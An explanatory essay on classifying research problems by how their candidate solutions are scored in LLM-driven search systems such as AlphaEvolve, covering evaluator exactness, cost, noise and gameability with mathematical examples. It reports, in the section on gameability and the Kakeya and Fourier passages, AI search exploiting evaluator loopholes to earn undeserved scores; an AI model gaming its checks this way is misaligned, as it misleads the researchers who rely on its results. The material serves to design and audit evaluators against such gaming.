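# Classifying research problems by how their candidate solutions can be scored

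## What an evaluator does in automated discovery

Automated discovery is the use of software to find new solutions to research problems, such as an algorithm with fewer steps or a tighter packing of shapes. In most current systems, the software proposes a solution, called a candidate, runs a procedure to score it, and bases its next proposals on candidates that scored well. The scoring procedure is called the evaluator, and the repeated cycle is called the search loop. The score is the loop's only information about a candidate's quality, so the evaluator limits what the loop can find.

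Research problems differ in the evaluators they allow. A short calculation can check whether two numbers multiply to a third. Testing whether a drug works takes months of trials, and for a research plan there may be nothing better than an expert's opinion. It therefore makes sense to classify problems by their evaluators. Four properties of an evaluator matter most: what a high score establishes, what time and resources one evaluation requires, how much the score varies by chance, and how easily search can raise the score without improving the solution.

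### One turn of the search loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a search system of the same name from Google DeepMind. One of the smaller problems the system worked on was to find the smallest regular hexagon that can hold eleven regular hexagons of side 1 without overlap. The eleven hexagons can be placed anywhere inside it, at any angle. A hexagon's area grows with the square of its side, so the side of the outer hexagon, R, must be at least the square root of 11, about 3.317. The best arrangement known before AlphaEvolve had R = 3.943, and AlphaEvolve found one with R = 3.931.

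A researcher using AlphaEvolve supplies an evaluation function and a starting program with the editable parts marked. The starting program can be crude. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests a later system of the same general design on the same eleven hexagons, and starts with them in a fixed grid inside a frame of side 8, which is large enough to hold them all.

Each turn starts from a database of programs and their scores. The system draws one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model responds with an edit that specifies a passage of the parent's code and its replacement. The system applies the edit and passes the child program to the evaluator, which runs it and returns one or more scores. The child and its scores are then added to the database for use in later turns. The database favours strong programs but also keeps varied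 ones, since a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck. In one *DeltaEvolve* run on the hexagons, the programs went from the fixed grid to a method that repeatedly squeezes the frame and pushes overlapping pieces apart.

For problems like this one, AlphaEvolve's candidates were mostly search programs. Each program started from the best arrangement so far and had a fixed time to improve on it (Novikov and colleagues mention 1,000 seconds), and the evaluator scored the program by the best arrangement it found. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that the advantage is that one slow call to a language model starts a search that can try millions of constructions with little compute. One evaluation can therefore take many minutes, even though checking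 a single arrangement takes almost no time.

Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, write the loop in a general form. At step t, the system samples parents S(t) from an archive A(t) of scored programs and builds a prompt P(t). The language model generates a child program x(t+1) from the parents and the prompt. The evaluator returns a score y(t+1) = E(x(t+1); C), where C is the task, and the system adds the new program and its score to the archive. The task enters the loop through the prompt, which specifies what to attempt, and through E, which alone measures whether the attempt worked. An error in E therefore affects more than one ranking, because a candidate with an undeserved high score can become a parent and influence later candidates.

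Novikov and colleagues tested what the scores add to the language model's own ability by switching off the evolutionary loop and giving the model the same starting program every time. Results were worse on both tasks they tried, fast matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. So the loop does help, at least on problems with evaluators as good as those two have.

### The score and the target

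The target is what the researcher wants to improve. In the hexagon problem, it is the R of an arrangement that is actually free of overlaps. The score is whatever number the evaluator returns, which it can produce in several ways.

*DeltaEvolve* first checks whether an arrangement of 11 convex pieces in a frame is legal, then scores it by the size of the frame. The evaluator tests all 55 pairs of pieces for overlap using the separating axis theorem, by which two convex shapes are disjoint exactly when a straight line can run between them. It also checks that every piece lies inside the frame. An arrangement with any overlap or protrusion beyond a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ scores zero. A legal arrangement scores 1/R, where R is the frame's side length, relative to a reference value of 0.2544 (a side of about 3.931). The opening grid, in a frame of side 8, therefore starts at roughly half the reference.

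Georgiev and colleagues gave partial credit to arrangements with overlaps. The search tried to minimize a score equal to the scale of the frame plus a penalty for the area of any overlap, and they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement would contain an overlap. This lets the search pass through arrangements with small overlaps on its way to a good legal one. They report that in some cases smooth scores of this sort guided the search better than all-or-nothing scores. The drawback is that the score of an overlapping arrangement is not the size of any legal packing.

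Even the task statement can create a gap between what is scored and what is wanted. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) fixes the outer hexagon with a flat side on top and its centre at the origin, which loses nothing because any arrangement can be moved and rotated to fit. But it also asks for code that is valid for any number of pieces from 1 to 25, while the benchmark uses only 11, so a program could do very well at 11 and poorly at 17.

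A short equation separates the ways in which a score can mislead. For a candidate x,

s(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e

where s is the score, f is the candidate's true quality, b is systematic error and e is chance error. The systematic error belongs to the candidate and comes back unchanged each time the evaluator scores it. The chance error is different on every scoring and averages out to zero.

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model for its theory of the search loop, in which the score equals the true objective plus random noise, with no b. In that model, averaging enough scores of the same candidate always recovers its true value. This is a reasonable simplification for a theorem about sample sizes, but it leaves out errors that averaging cannot remove, which a search loop can exploit heavily.

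The hexagon problem has both kinds of error. With f(x) equal to 1/R, the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ produces a small b, because two pieces that overlap by less than a millionth of a side length still count as disjoint, and the arrangement scores slightly too well every time. This error hardly matters, since pushing the pieces apart and enlarging the frame by one part in a million would remove all such overlaps and add only about four millionths to R, whereas AlphaEvolve improved R by 0.012. The geometry contributes nothing to e, but the final score in *DeltaEvolve* also depends on a program's computing time, which fluctuates from run to run. The step from 3.943 to 3.931 raises 1/R by only 0.3 per cent, so if time carries much weight, a program with a lucky timing could outrank one that found a better packing.

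The division between b and e depends partly on what counts as scoring a candidate again. Suppose an evaluator tests an optimisation program on random starting points but fixes the random seed, so the points never change. Every repetition then gives the same score, and e appears to be zero. But a program that happens to suit those points keeps its advantage each time, so the effect of luck is counted in b instead of e.

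### The four properties

An evaluator is *exact* for a stated claim if b and e are both zero when f is the quantity in the claim. Exactness therefore depends on what the claim says. The hexagon check is exact for the claim "these pieces fit in a frame of side R, to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶" and very slightly inexact for the same claim without the tolerance. It does not test whether a better arrangement exists.

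*Cost* is the time, money or material that it takes to score one candidate once.

*Noise* is the spread of e, for instance its standard deviation when the evaluator scores the same candidate many times.

*Gameability* is the largest b that search can produce, even though b may be close to zero for an ordinary candidate. The loop selects on s, and a gain in b raises s exactly as much as an equal gain in f, so selection will favour candidates with a large b if the language model can generate them. An evaluator can therefore appear sound on every solution humans have submitted and still fail when a search loop uses it.

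An evaluator can have some of these properties and lack others. The one AlphaEvolve used to search for matrix multiplication procedures was exact but slow. Volker Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications of single numbers, and AlphaEvolve found a procedure for complex-valued matrices that uses 48. To score a candidate, the evaluator ran a numerical optimiser from many random starting points and rounded every entry of the result to the nearest integer or half-integer. After the rounding, exact arithmetic can check whether the procedure multiplies matrices correctly, with no numerical error. The slow part is the optimisation. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 compute-hours on a single candidate because it needs only thousands of proposals. Its predecessor FunSearch used millions, and needed each evaluation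 to take at most 20 minutes on one processor.

Timing code takes little compute, but the same code rarely takes exactly the same time twice. One task in *DeltaEvolve* is to write a faster program for two-dimensional convolution, a standard operation in image processing. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the candidate, and the default limit for an evaluation is 300 seconds. Because timings vary, the evaluator does some warm-up runs first and then times the candidate repeatedly.

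The third case, an evaluator that is repeatable but gameable, is the easiest to overlook, because a score that never changes looks trustworthy. Georgiev and colleagues describe their evaluators as deterministic code, but report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. One cause was checking a condition that must hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at separate points. Suppose a function must never fall below zero and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes at all of those points but is negative at 0.15. Scoring it again would give the same wrong answer, so e is zero, while b can be as large as the gaps in the grid allow.

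This independence has limits. An exact evaluator rules out noise and gaming for the stated claim, but not for a target that differs from it. For example, an algorithm with fewer multiplications may not run faster on a given chip. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but requires more evaluations. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the number of evaluations needed to find a candidate within a margin ε of the best grows with σ²/ε², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so halving the margin quadruples the number of evaluations.

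### Problems without an automatic evaluator

Everything so far assumes that a computer can produce the score. Novikov and colleagues name this reliance on an automated metric as the main limitation of AlphaEvolve because it "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". In the natural sciences, only some experiments can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve can also take scores from a language model that grades ideas, but the team had not optimised it for that use.

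Such problems still fit the score equation. A chemist who tests a catalyst by hand gets a number with a true part, a systematic error and a chance error, and Chen and colleagues count physical experiments among the evaluations that might add to the cost of a search. But the chemist lacks an evaluator that runs thousands of times without her. The obstacle is cost, which can change when someone builds a robot or a good simulator. The further claim that problems with easily checked solutions are the ones search will go on to solve needs separate evidence.

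### The order of the work

A researcher classifying a problem should first state what the score establishes, because b and e have no meaning until f is defined. The next step is to estimate the resources each evaluation needs, since they determine how many evaluations the remaining tests can use. The researcher then measures noise by scoring the same candidates repeatedly. This has to come before the test for gaming, because a rise in score smaller than the noise may be due to chance. The researcher assigns the class last, and it applies to the problem together with its evaluator. The eleven-hexagon problem falls in one class if the score measures only geometry, and may well fall in another if the score also includes running time.

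## Stating what a high score establishes

To classify a problem, a researcher writes down what a perfect score would establish and compares it with the target. The two are close for the eleven hexagons but further apart for a program that has passed a thousand tests. Passing the tests shows that the program gave the right output on those thousand inputs, while the target is a program that is right on every input.

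Evaluators produce five kinds of result. The strongest is a certificate, a candidate that includes its own proof, so a mechanical check is enough to establish the claim. The second strongest is an exact count of a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target. The third is correctness on tested inputs, the fourth is an estimate from a sample or a simulation, and the weakest is an opinion.

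### Strassen's seven products

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. The top-left entry of the product, for example, is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and the other three entries also need two multiplications each. Strassen's method needs seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write the products as follows:

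- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The four entries of the result are then c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆, c₁₂ = p₂ + p₁, c₂₁ = p₆ + p₃ and c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃. To check the first of these, expand its four parts:

- p₅ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- p₄ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂
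- −p₂ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- p₆ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the correct entry. The other three entries work out the same way. The cancellation holds for any matrix entries, so testing the method on sample matrices is unnecessary.

The expansion keeps the a to the left of the b in every term, so the entries can be objects for which order matters, including matrices. Two 4 × 4 matrices can therefore be multiplied by cutting each into four 2 × 2 blocks and treating the blocks as entries. Strassen's formulas then use seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers by the same formulas, for a total of 49, compared with 64 by the ordinary method.

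A procedure that relies on ab = ba fails when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues note that 4 × 4 procedures with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that nobody can apply them recursively to larger matrices. The claim for this problem should therefore be that the procedure uses fewer than 49 multiplications and also works on blocks.

### Checking the 48-product scheme

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying complex 4 × 4 matrices is a list of 48 products, each with three sets of 16 weights. The first set combines the entries of the first matrix into the left factor, the second combines the entries of the second matrix into the right factor, and the third gives how much the product contributes to each entry of the result.

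The check is the expansion above on a larger scale. It computes a sum for every choice of one entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the result. Each sum adds up 48 numbers, one for each product, found by multiplying the three corresponding weights. The sum must be 1 if the two chosen input entries are multiplied together in the formula for the chosen result entry, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such sums, and 64 of them must equal 1. Strassen's method has 64 sums in total, and the expansion of c₁₁ covered 16 of them.

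The real and imaginary parts of the weights are integers or half-integers. Doubling every weight makes these parts whole numbers and changes the required sums to 8 and 0, so a computer can run the whole check in integer arithmetic. The evaluator rounds before this check, so rounding can make a valid scheme fail but cannot make an invalid one pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Janus* that the check takes less than a millisecond.

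The claim should also state the number system. An earlier system had already found a scheme with 47 products for matrices whose entries are only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 48 was a record only for number systems like the complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues later removed the need for complex numbers. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two factors changes the weights of the scheme, but not the result of the matrix multiplication or the number of products in the scheme. They found a choice of inserted matrices that makes every weight rational, and the resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. A reader can confirm it with the same 4,096 sums, without knowing how they found it.

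### Checking 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number in dimension d is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

The candidate is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. Novikov and colleagues require that no point is the origin and that any two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin.

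To see why this is enough, take two of the points, x and y. The squared distance between them is

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y

By the condition, this is at least the larger of |x|² and |y|². So 2x·y is at most the smaller of the two, and hence at most |x||y|. Since x·y equals |x||y| times the cosine of the angle between the points as seen from the origin, the cosine is at most 1/2 and the angle is at least 60 degrees. For each point, a unit sphere centred in that direction at distance 2 from the origin touches the central sphere. Any two of these centres are separated by at least 60 degrees, so they are at least 2 apart and the spheres do not overlap.

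The three-dimensional case can be checked by hand. Twelve points have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each has squared length 2, and the smallest squared distance between any two is also 2, which proves that 12 spheres fit.

For 593 points there are 175,528 pairs. Squared lengths and squared distances of whole-number points are whole numbers, so each comparison is exact. Placing the points on a sphere would require dividing each one by its length, which is usually irrational, but the argument above avoids that step. The same approach works for far larger arrangements. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (Lin, 2026) publishes certificates with an exact check of all pairs, and its arrangement in dimension 38 has about 605,000 points, or more than 180 billion pairs.

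### Rounding and tolerance

During the search, the kissing evaluator was less strict. Georgiev and colleagues scored an arrangement by its total overlap, computed in floating-point arithmetic. This arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits, usually about 16, and rounds away the rest. A total of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but rounding often leaves the total slightly above zero. They found that if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could convert the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

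That conversion can fail. In 12 dimensions the record is 841 spheres. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports 842 points on the sphere with a largest pairwise cosine of 0.5009, but a valid arrangement allows at most 0.5. It adds that its authors had not managed to turn the points into a valid arrangement. The closest centres are about 1.998 apart instead of at least 2. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.001 on the cosine would have accepted the points as a new record, even though whether 842 spheres fit is still an open question.

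The hexagon evaluator's tolerance is harmless by comparison, because a slightly larger frame removes any overlap. A kissing arrangement has no frame to enlarge, so if moving the spheres cannot remove the overlaps, at least one sphere has to be removed and the record is lost. The importance of a tolerance is therefore better judged by how much score the candidate would lose if it had to satisfy the condition exactly than by the tolerance's size.

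A researcher can detect this kind of error by rescoring the best candidates with more digits of precision. A violation caused by rounding shrinks as the precision increases, while a real one stays the same. Finding that the best candidates all lie just inside the tolerance is also a warning sign.

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding error by storing every number as a fraction. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in the seventeenth digit, whereas 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. The fractions can grow long and slow the check down. For one problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that uses rational arithmetic.

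Interval arithmetic is another way to fix this, and it also handles numbers that are not fractions, such as square roots. The computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and always rounds outwards, so the true value lies between them. If a cosine lies between 0.49997 and 0.49998, the two spheres do not overlap. If it lies between 0.49999 and 0.50001, the computer needs more digits. But when two spheres touch, the cosine is exactly 1/2, and the interval will straddle 1/2 however many digits the computer uses, unless the arithmetic happens to be exact. Whole-number coordinates are therefore better for arrangements in which many spheres touch.

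Sometimes the condition involves infinitely many points, and more digits do not help. Researchers can then restrict the candidates to a form for which checking finitely many points is enough. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find a non-negative function f on an interval of length 1/2 that makes the peak of its convolution with itself as low as possible relative to the square of the integral of f. This convolution is the integral of f(t − x)f(x) over x. Novikov and colleagues used functions that are constant on each of 600 equal steps. The convolution of such a function with itself consists of straight segments, so its peak lies at one of 1,199 known corners. If the step heights are fractions, all the values to compare are fractions too.

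On a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues allowed arbitrary functions and computed the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. The authors say they would use step functions if they tried the problem again. A score beyond a proven limit is the clearest sign of a faulty check, but this sign is available only for problems where someone has proved a limit.

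Two numbers can also agree to many digits without being equal. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a proposed formula for a constant if it matches a high-precision numerical value. In the benchmark's own description, accepted formulas are conjectures until someone proves them. This caution is reasonable because e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to about 30 significant digits but is not a whole number.

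### What a failed search leaves open

The 593 spheres prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but they don't show whether 594 is possible. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25-31* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier results that a group of collaborating AI agents later reached 604. The certificate for 593 is still valid, but it no longer gives the best lower bound.

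An upper bound needs a different argument, one that covers every possible arrangement. In 11 dimensions the best upper bound that Georgiev and colleagues list is 868, and they had no way to use AlphaEvolve to lower it. The upper and lower bounds sometimes meet, as in 24 dimensions, where a known arrangement has 196,560 spheres and a proof shows that no arrangement has more. In most dimensions a gap remains, and a valid certificate may be far from the best possible. According to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), the only bounds available for dimensions 49 to 63 until recently came from combining a 48-dimensional arrangement with a small one in the remaining dimensions.

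A long search that stalls has not necessarily reached the limit. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on problems with known answers, including the best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which limits how often the local averages of a function can be large. The constant is (11 + √61)/12, about 1.5675, and any example gives a lower bound for it. AlphaEvolve's search reached 1.5080. Human mathematicians had also once settled on too low a value, conjecturing that the constant was 1.5 until someone found a better example.

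The same asymmetry affects searches for counterexamples. Sendov's conjecture is that if all the roots of a polynomial lie in a disc of radius 1, then every root has a critical point (a root of the derivative) within distance 1. A single polynomial could refute it. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to it or to a stronger version by Schmeisser, and both remain open in general.

If an evaluator accepts only constructions, some problems may therefore have no solution it would accept. Adamczewski cites an estimate from *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems with a purpose-built verifier for each, that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. On such a problem the score stays at zero however good the search is, so a researcher cannot tell from the score whether the problem is unsolvable or just hard.

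### Proof checkers

Formal proof can remove the asymmetry. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the statement and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Adamczewski gave language models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, stated in Lean, and accepted a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. This makes a false conjecture as valid a task as a true one. The exception is a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms.

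The kernel establishes that a proof is valid. An evaluator also has to check that it proves the intended formal statement, since a program could submit a valid proof of something easier. Adamczewski does this with SafeVerify, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects any change to the definitions the statement depends on, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The model works in an isolated environment, so it cannot tamper with the checker. The result still depends on trusting the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation.

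No checker of this kind can verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone conjectures that a(n) − n² is never zero, where a(n) is some sequence of whole numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. A careless translation that uses this subtraction would be false if a(n) is less than n² for some n, and the kernel would accept a disproof of it, though the original conjecture might well be true.

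Such errors are hard to rule out. People reviewed the 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski did not review the rest and thinks some are probably wrong. He also expects wrong statements to be easier to resolve than right ones, which would make errors more common among the resolved conjectures than in the whole set. A second checker, Comparator, did not confirm accepted solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. The practical fix is for someone who knows the subject to read the statements, starting with those that were resolved quickly, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

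A valid proof also doesn't show that the theorem matters. For 47 per cent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references, and Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures have received little attention. The evaluator is about as good as any at judging whether a conjecture has been resolved, but the number of resolved conjectures is only a proxy for progress in number theory.

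### An exact count of a proxy

The number of products in a matrix multiplication scheme certifies that this many multiplications are enough, but it is only a proxy for speed. Most people who want a better scheme want faster multiplication, and the count leaves out everything else that takes time.

Strassen's method uses 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, 25 operations in all, while the ordinary method uses 8 multiplications and 4 additions, 12 in all. Strassen's method is therefore a poor choice for two small matrices of numbers. It works better when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them.

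The 48-product schemes differ from one another in the same way. Dumas and colleagues give two versions of theirs for large n × n matrices, with the total number of operations growing as about 10.84 × n^2.79 in one and 7 × n^2.79 in the other. An evaluator that counts products would score them equally, although one uses about a third fewer operations. The count also doesn't measure rounding error, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers another scheme with 48 multiplications. Scoring a sorting routine by its number of instructions has the same weakness.

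The evaluator can't reveal this kind of loss, because the count is correct every time and more digits or repetitions will only confirm it. The researcher has to measure the target itself on a few candidates and see whether it ranks them in the same order as the proxy. If the orders disagree, the researcher can score the target directly. When Novikov and colleagues improved a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, they scored candidates by their running time on real chips. The researcher can also keep the count and claim only what it shows, which is fine in a paper about the number of multiplications.

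### Correctness on tested inputs

For most software, no short calculation like Strassen's covers every input, so the evaluator runs the program on some inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models, Novikov and colleagues' evaluator compared each version with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

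The tests alone would have supported a much weaker claim. A program that fails on 0.3 per cent of inputs has a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 independent random tests. Some faults are far rarer. If a program fails only when two random 32-bit numbers are equal, one test has about one chance in four billion of finding the fault.

How much a test establishes depends on how errors are spread over the inputs. If one wrong weight breaks a matrix multiplication scheme, the result will be wrong for almost every pair of matrices, so a single random test will nearly always expose the error. But in a general program, an error in a branch that rarely runs can go undetected through any number of random tests. Such errors show up on new inputs or, more often, on inputs chosen to be awkward, such as those that are empty, very large, or full of repeated values.

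If there are few enough inputs, the evaluator can test them all. Otherwise, showing that a solution works on the untested inputs requires a proof. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces where arithmetic is modulo a prime p. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes, but they wanted constructions that work for infinitely many. When a construction did well, they asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for its size and a proof, then compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. They say this agreement gave them "some confidence". For one construction, they also had another system, AlphaProof, formalize the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so they checked the argument by hand.

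Researchers can also limit the candidates so that none of them can be incorrect. In the matrix multiplication routine for Gemini, AlphaEvolve could change only how the program divides the matrices into tiles, while the mathematical operation stayed fixed. A bad candidate would be slow, but it would still give the right answer. However, this limit prevents the search from finding improvements outside the part it may edit.

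### Estimates and opinions

A high score in a simulation establishes only how well a solution performs in the simulator. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres that would leave less capacity unusable. Novikov and colleagues scored each rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads. If the simulator was accurate, a high score established that the rule would have done well on those workloads. The researchers then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. This checked whether the rule worked on other workloads, but the result still depended on the simulator's accuracy. They could confirm the simulated gain, an average of 0.7 per cent of total computing resources, only after they had introduced the rule across Google's machines.

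Sampling gives only an estimate, even when the quantity has an exact definition. In a three-dimensional Kakeya problem, the aim is to place slanted prisms so that their union has as little volume as possible. Georgiev and colleagues estimated that volume by checking what fraction of many sampled points fell inside the union. If the union fills a tenth of the sampled region, a million independent random points give the volume with a standard error of about 0.3 per cent. That may be accurate enough to guide a search, but proving a bound requires computing the final candidate's volume exactly.

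Experiments, too, often measure only the start of what the researcher cares about. To find a charging method that makes a battery last longer, a researcher can charge and discharge a real cell until it fails or, as Liu and colleagues note, stop after 100 cycles and use the early data. A score based on the early data is an estimate of a proxy, so it has the weaknesses of both estimates and proxies.

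An opinion establishes that a particular judge, given particular instructions, preferred the candidate. It can still be useful for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, which Novikov and colleagues mention a language model can grade, either as an additional score or as a reason to discard a candidate. Opinions do the least harm when a stronger check decides the final result. AlphaProof Nexus, the system that first attempted the 492 conjectures, had to choose which unfinished proofs to develop, and an unfinished proof has no objective score. According to Adamczewski, language models ranked these proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search ended only when a finished proof passed validation. A bad ranking could therefore waste effort, but it could not cause a false proof to be accepted.

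## Measuring what each evaluation costs

Once the researcher knows what a score establishes, the next step is to estimate how many useful evaluations the budget allows. An evaluation is useful if it gives the search a new result to act on. A program that crashes adds little, and ten timings of one program to average out noise count as a single useful evaluation.

Money limits the total number of evaluations. Waiting time also matters, because the loop bases new candidates on earlier scores. The wait depends on how many evaluations can run at once. A researcher can rent a thousand processors for an afternoon, but a battery laboratory has a fixed number of test channels, and an expert who scores research plans can read only one at a time.

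### Evaluation times for five problems

Liu and colleagues designed Janus, a search system for problems with slow evaluators. To show how widely evaluation times vary, they list them for two of AlphaEvolve's problems and three from engineering. The last column of the table below converts each time into the number of evaluations that fit into 1,000 machine-hours, or about six weeks of running them one at a time on one machine. For the battery problem, a machine is a device that charges and discharges a single cell.

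| What the evaluator does | Time for one evaluation | Evaluations in 1,000 machine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the 48-product matrix scheme | about 0.7 milliseconds | about 5 billion |
| Checks 593 spheres in 11 dimensions | about 0.62 seconds | about 5.8 million |
| Simulates a photonic cavity, a tiny structure that traps light | about 10 hours | 100 |
| Simulates 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 networked computers | 11 to 27 hours | 37 to 91 |
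| Charges and discharges a battery cell 100 times | about 4 days | 10 |

The photonic simulation occupies 16 processor cores, so 1,000 core-hours would cover only six runs.

The counts in the first two rows are too high for a real search because the times cover only the final check of a finished scheme or arrangement. AlphaEvolve's evaluator usually has to run a search program first. If each program runs for 1,000 seconds, the 1,000 hours are enough for 3,600 candidates. If each candidate takes 100 compute-hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, the 1,000 hours are enough for 10, the same number as for the battery. The researcher should therefore time the whole evaluation, from when a candidate arrives to when its score is returned.

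The two cases with 10 evaluations still differ in waiting time. If the 100 compute-hours consist of independent runs from different random starting points, 100 machines can finish them in about an hour. A battery's charges have to happen one after another, so extra equipment lets the laboratory test more cells, but each result still takes four days.

### The cost of proposing candidates

The language model also costs money and takes time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search with AlphaEvolve that went through about 6,400 candidates. At list prices, the model calls cost an estimated $5,400, or 84 cents per candidate. Proposing five billion matrix schemes at that price would cost more than $4 billion, so no search will propose nearly as many schemes as a 0.7-millisecond check could score.

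At an assumed $1 per machine-hour, a 50-minute evaluation costs about as much as an 84-cent proposal. For shorter evaluations, the language model costs more than the evaluator.

Evaluating candidates can take much longer than running the language model. *InterEvolve* (2026) evolves reward programs for a humanoid robot, and each round takes 1 to 2 minutes in the language model and 16 to 34 minutes in simulation on one graphics processor. Even a language model that responded instantly would shorten a round by at most 11 per cent.

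The cost of evaluation also affects which language model to use. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models, one of which cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly simple problem in analysis, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published bound for less money, a few dollars in total. However, twice as many calls also means twice as many evaluations. Suppose the better model needs 1,000 calls at 60 cents each and the cheap one needs 2,000 calls at 2 cents each. The totals are $700 and $240 if each evaluation costs 10 cents, but $10,600 and $20,040 if each costs $10, which makes the better model less expensive overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model in their comparison did not find the most elaborate constructions.

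### Fewer candidates and longer evaluations

AlphaEvolve evaluates far fewer candidates than its predecessor FunSearch but can spend much longer on each. FunSearch also used small language models, whereas Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger ones. A million evaluations at FunSearch's limit of 20 minutes would take about 333,000 processor-hours, while a thousand evaluations of 100 hours would take 100,000. Better proposals can therefore make a slow evaluator practical by reducing the number of evaluations needed, without increasing total computing time.

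Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* more cautiously recommends keeping each evaluation to roughly 10 minutes or less so that the search loop keeps moving. At 10 minutes per candidate on one machine, 1,000 machine-hours cover 6,000 candidates, which fits the thousands that AlphaEvolve needs. The recommendation concerns waiting time, so a candidate can still use 100 compute-hours if the work divides perfectly across 600 machines. For evaluations that take too long on ordinary cloud machines, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a service that runs candidates in parallel as separate jobs on larger machines. This produces more results per day, but each candidate gets its score sooner only if the larger machine runs that job faster or the job can be divided.

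Long waits are a problem because improvements build on one another. AlphaEvolve needed 15 edits to turn a standard optimisation program into its improved search for matrix multiplication schemes. If each edit had to be tested for four days before the next could be made, the 15 edits would take 60 days, even with unlimited equipment and no failed attempts. At four days per test, a laboratory with 48 battery channels could test 336 cells in four weeks, but only in seven successive rounds.

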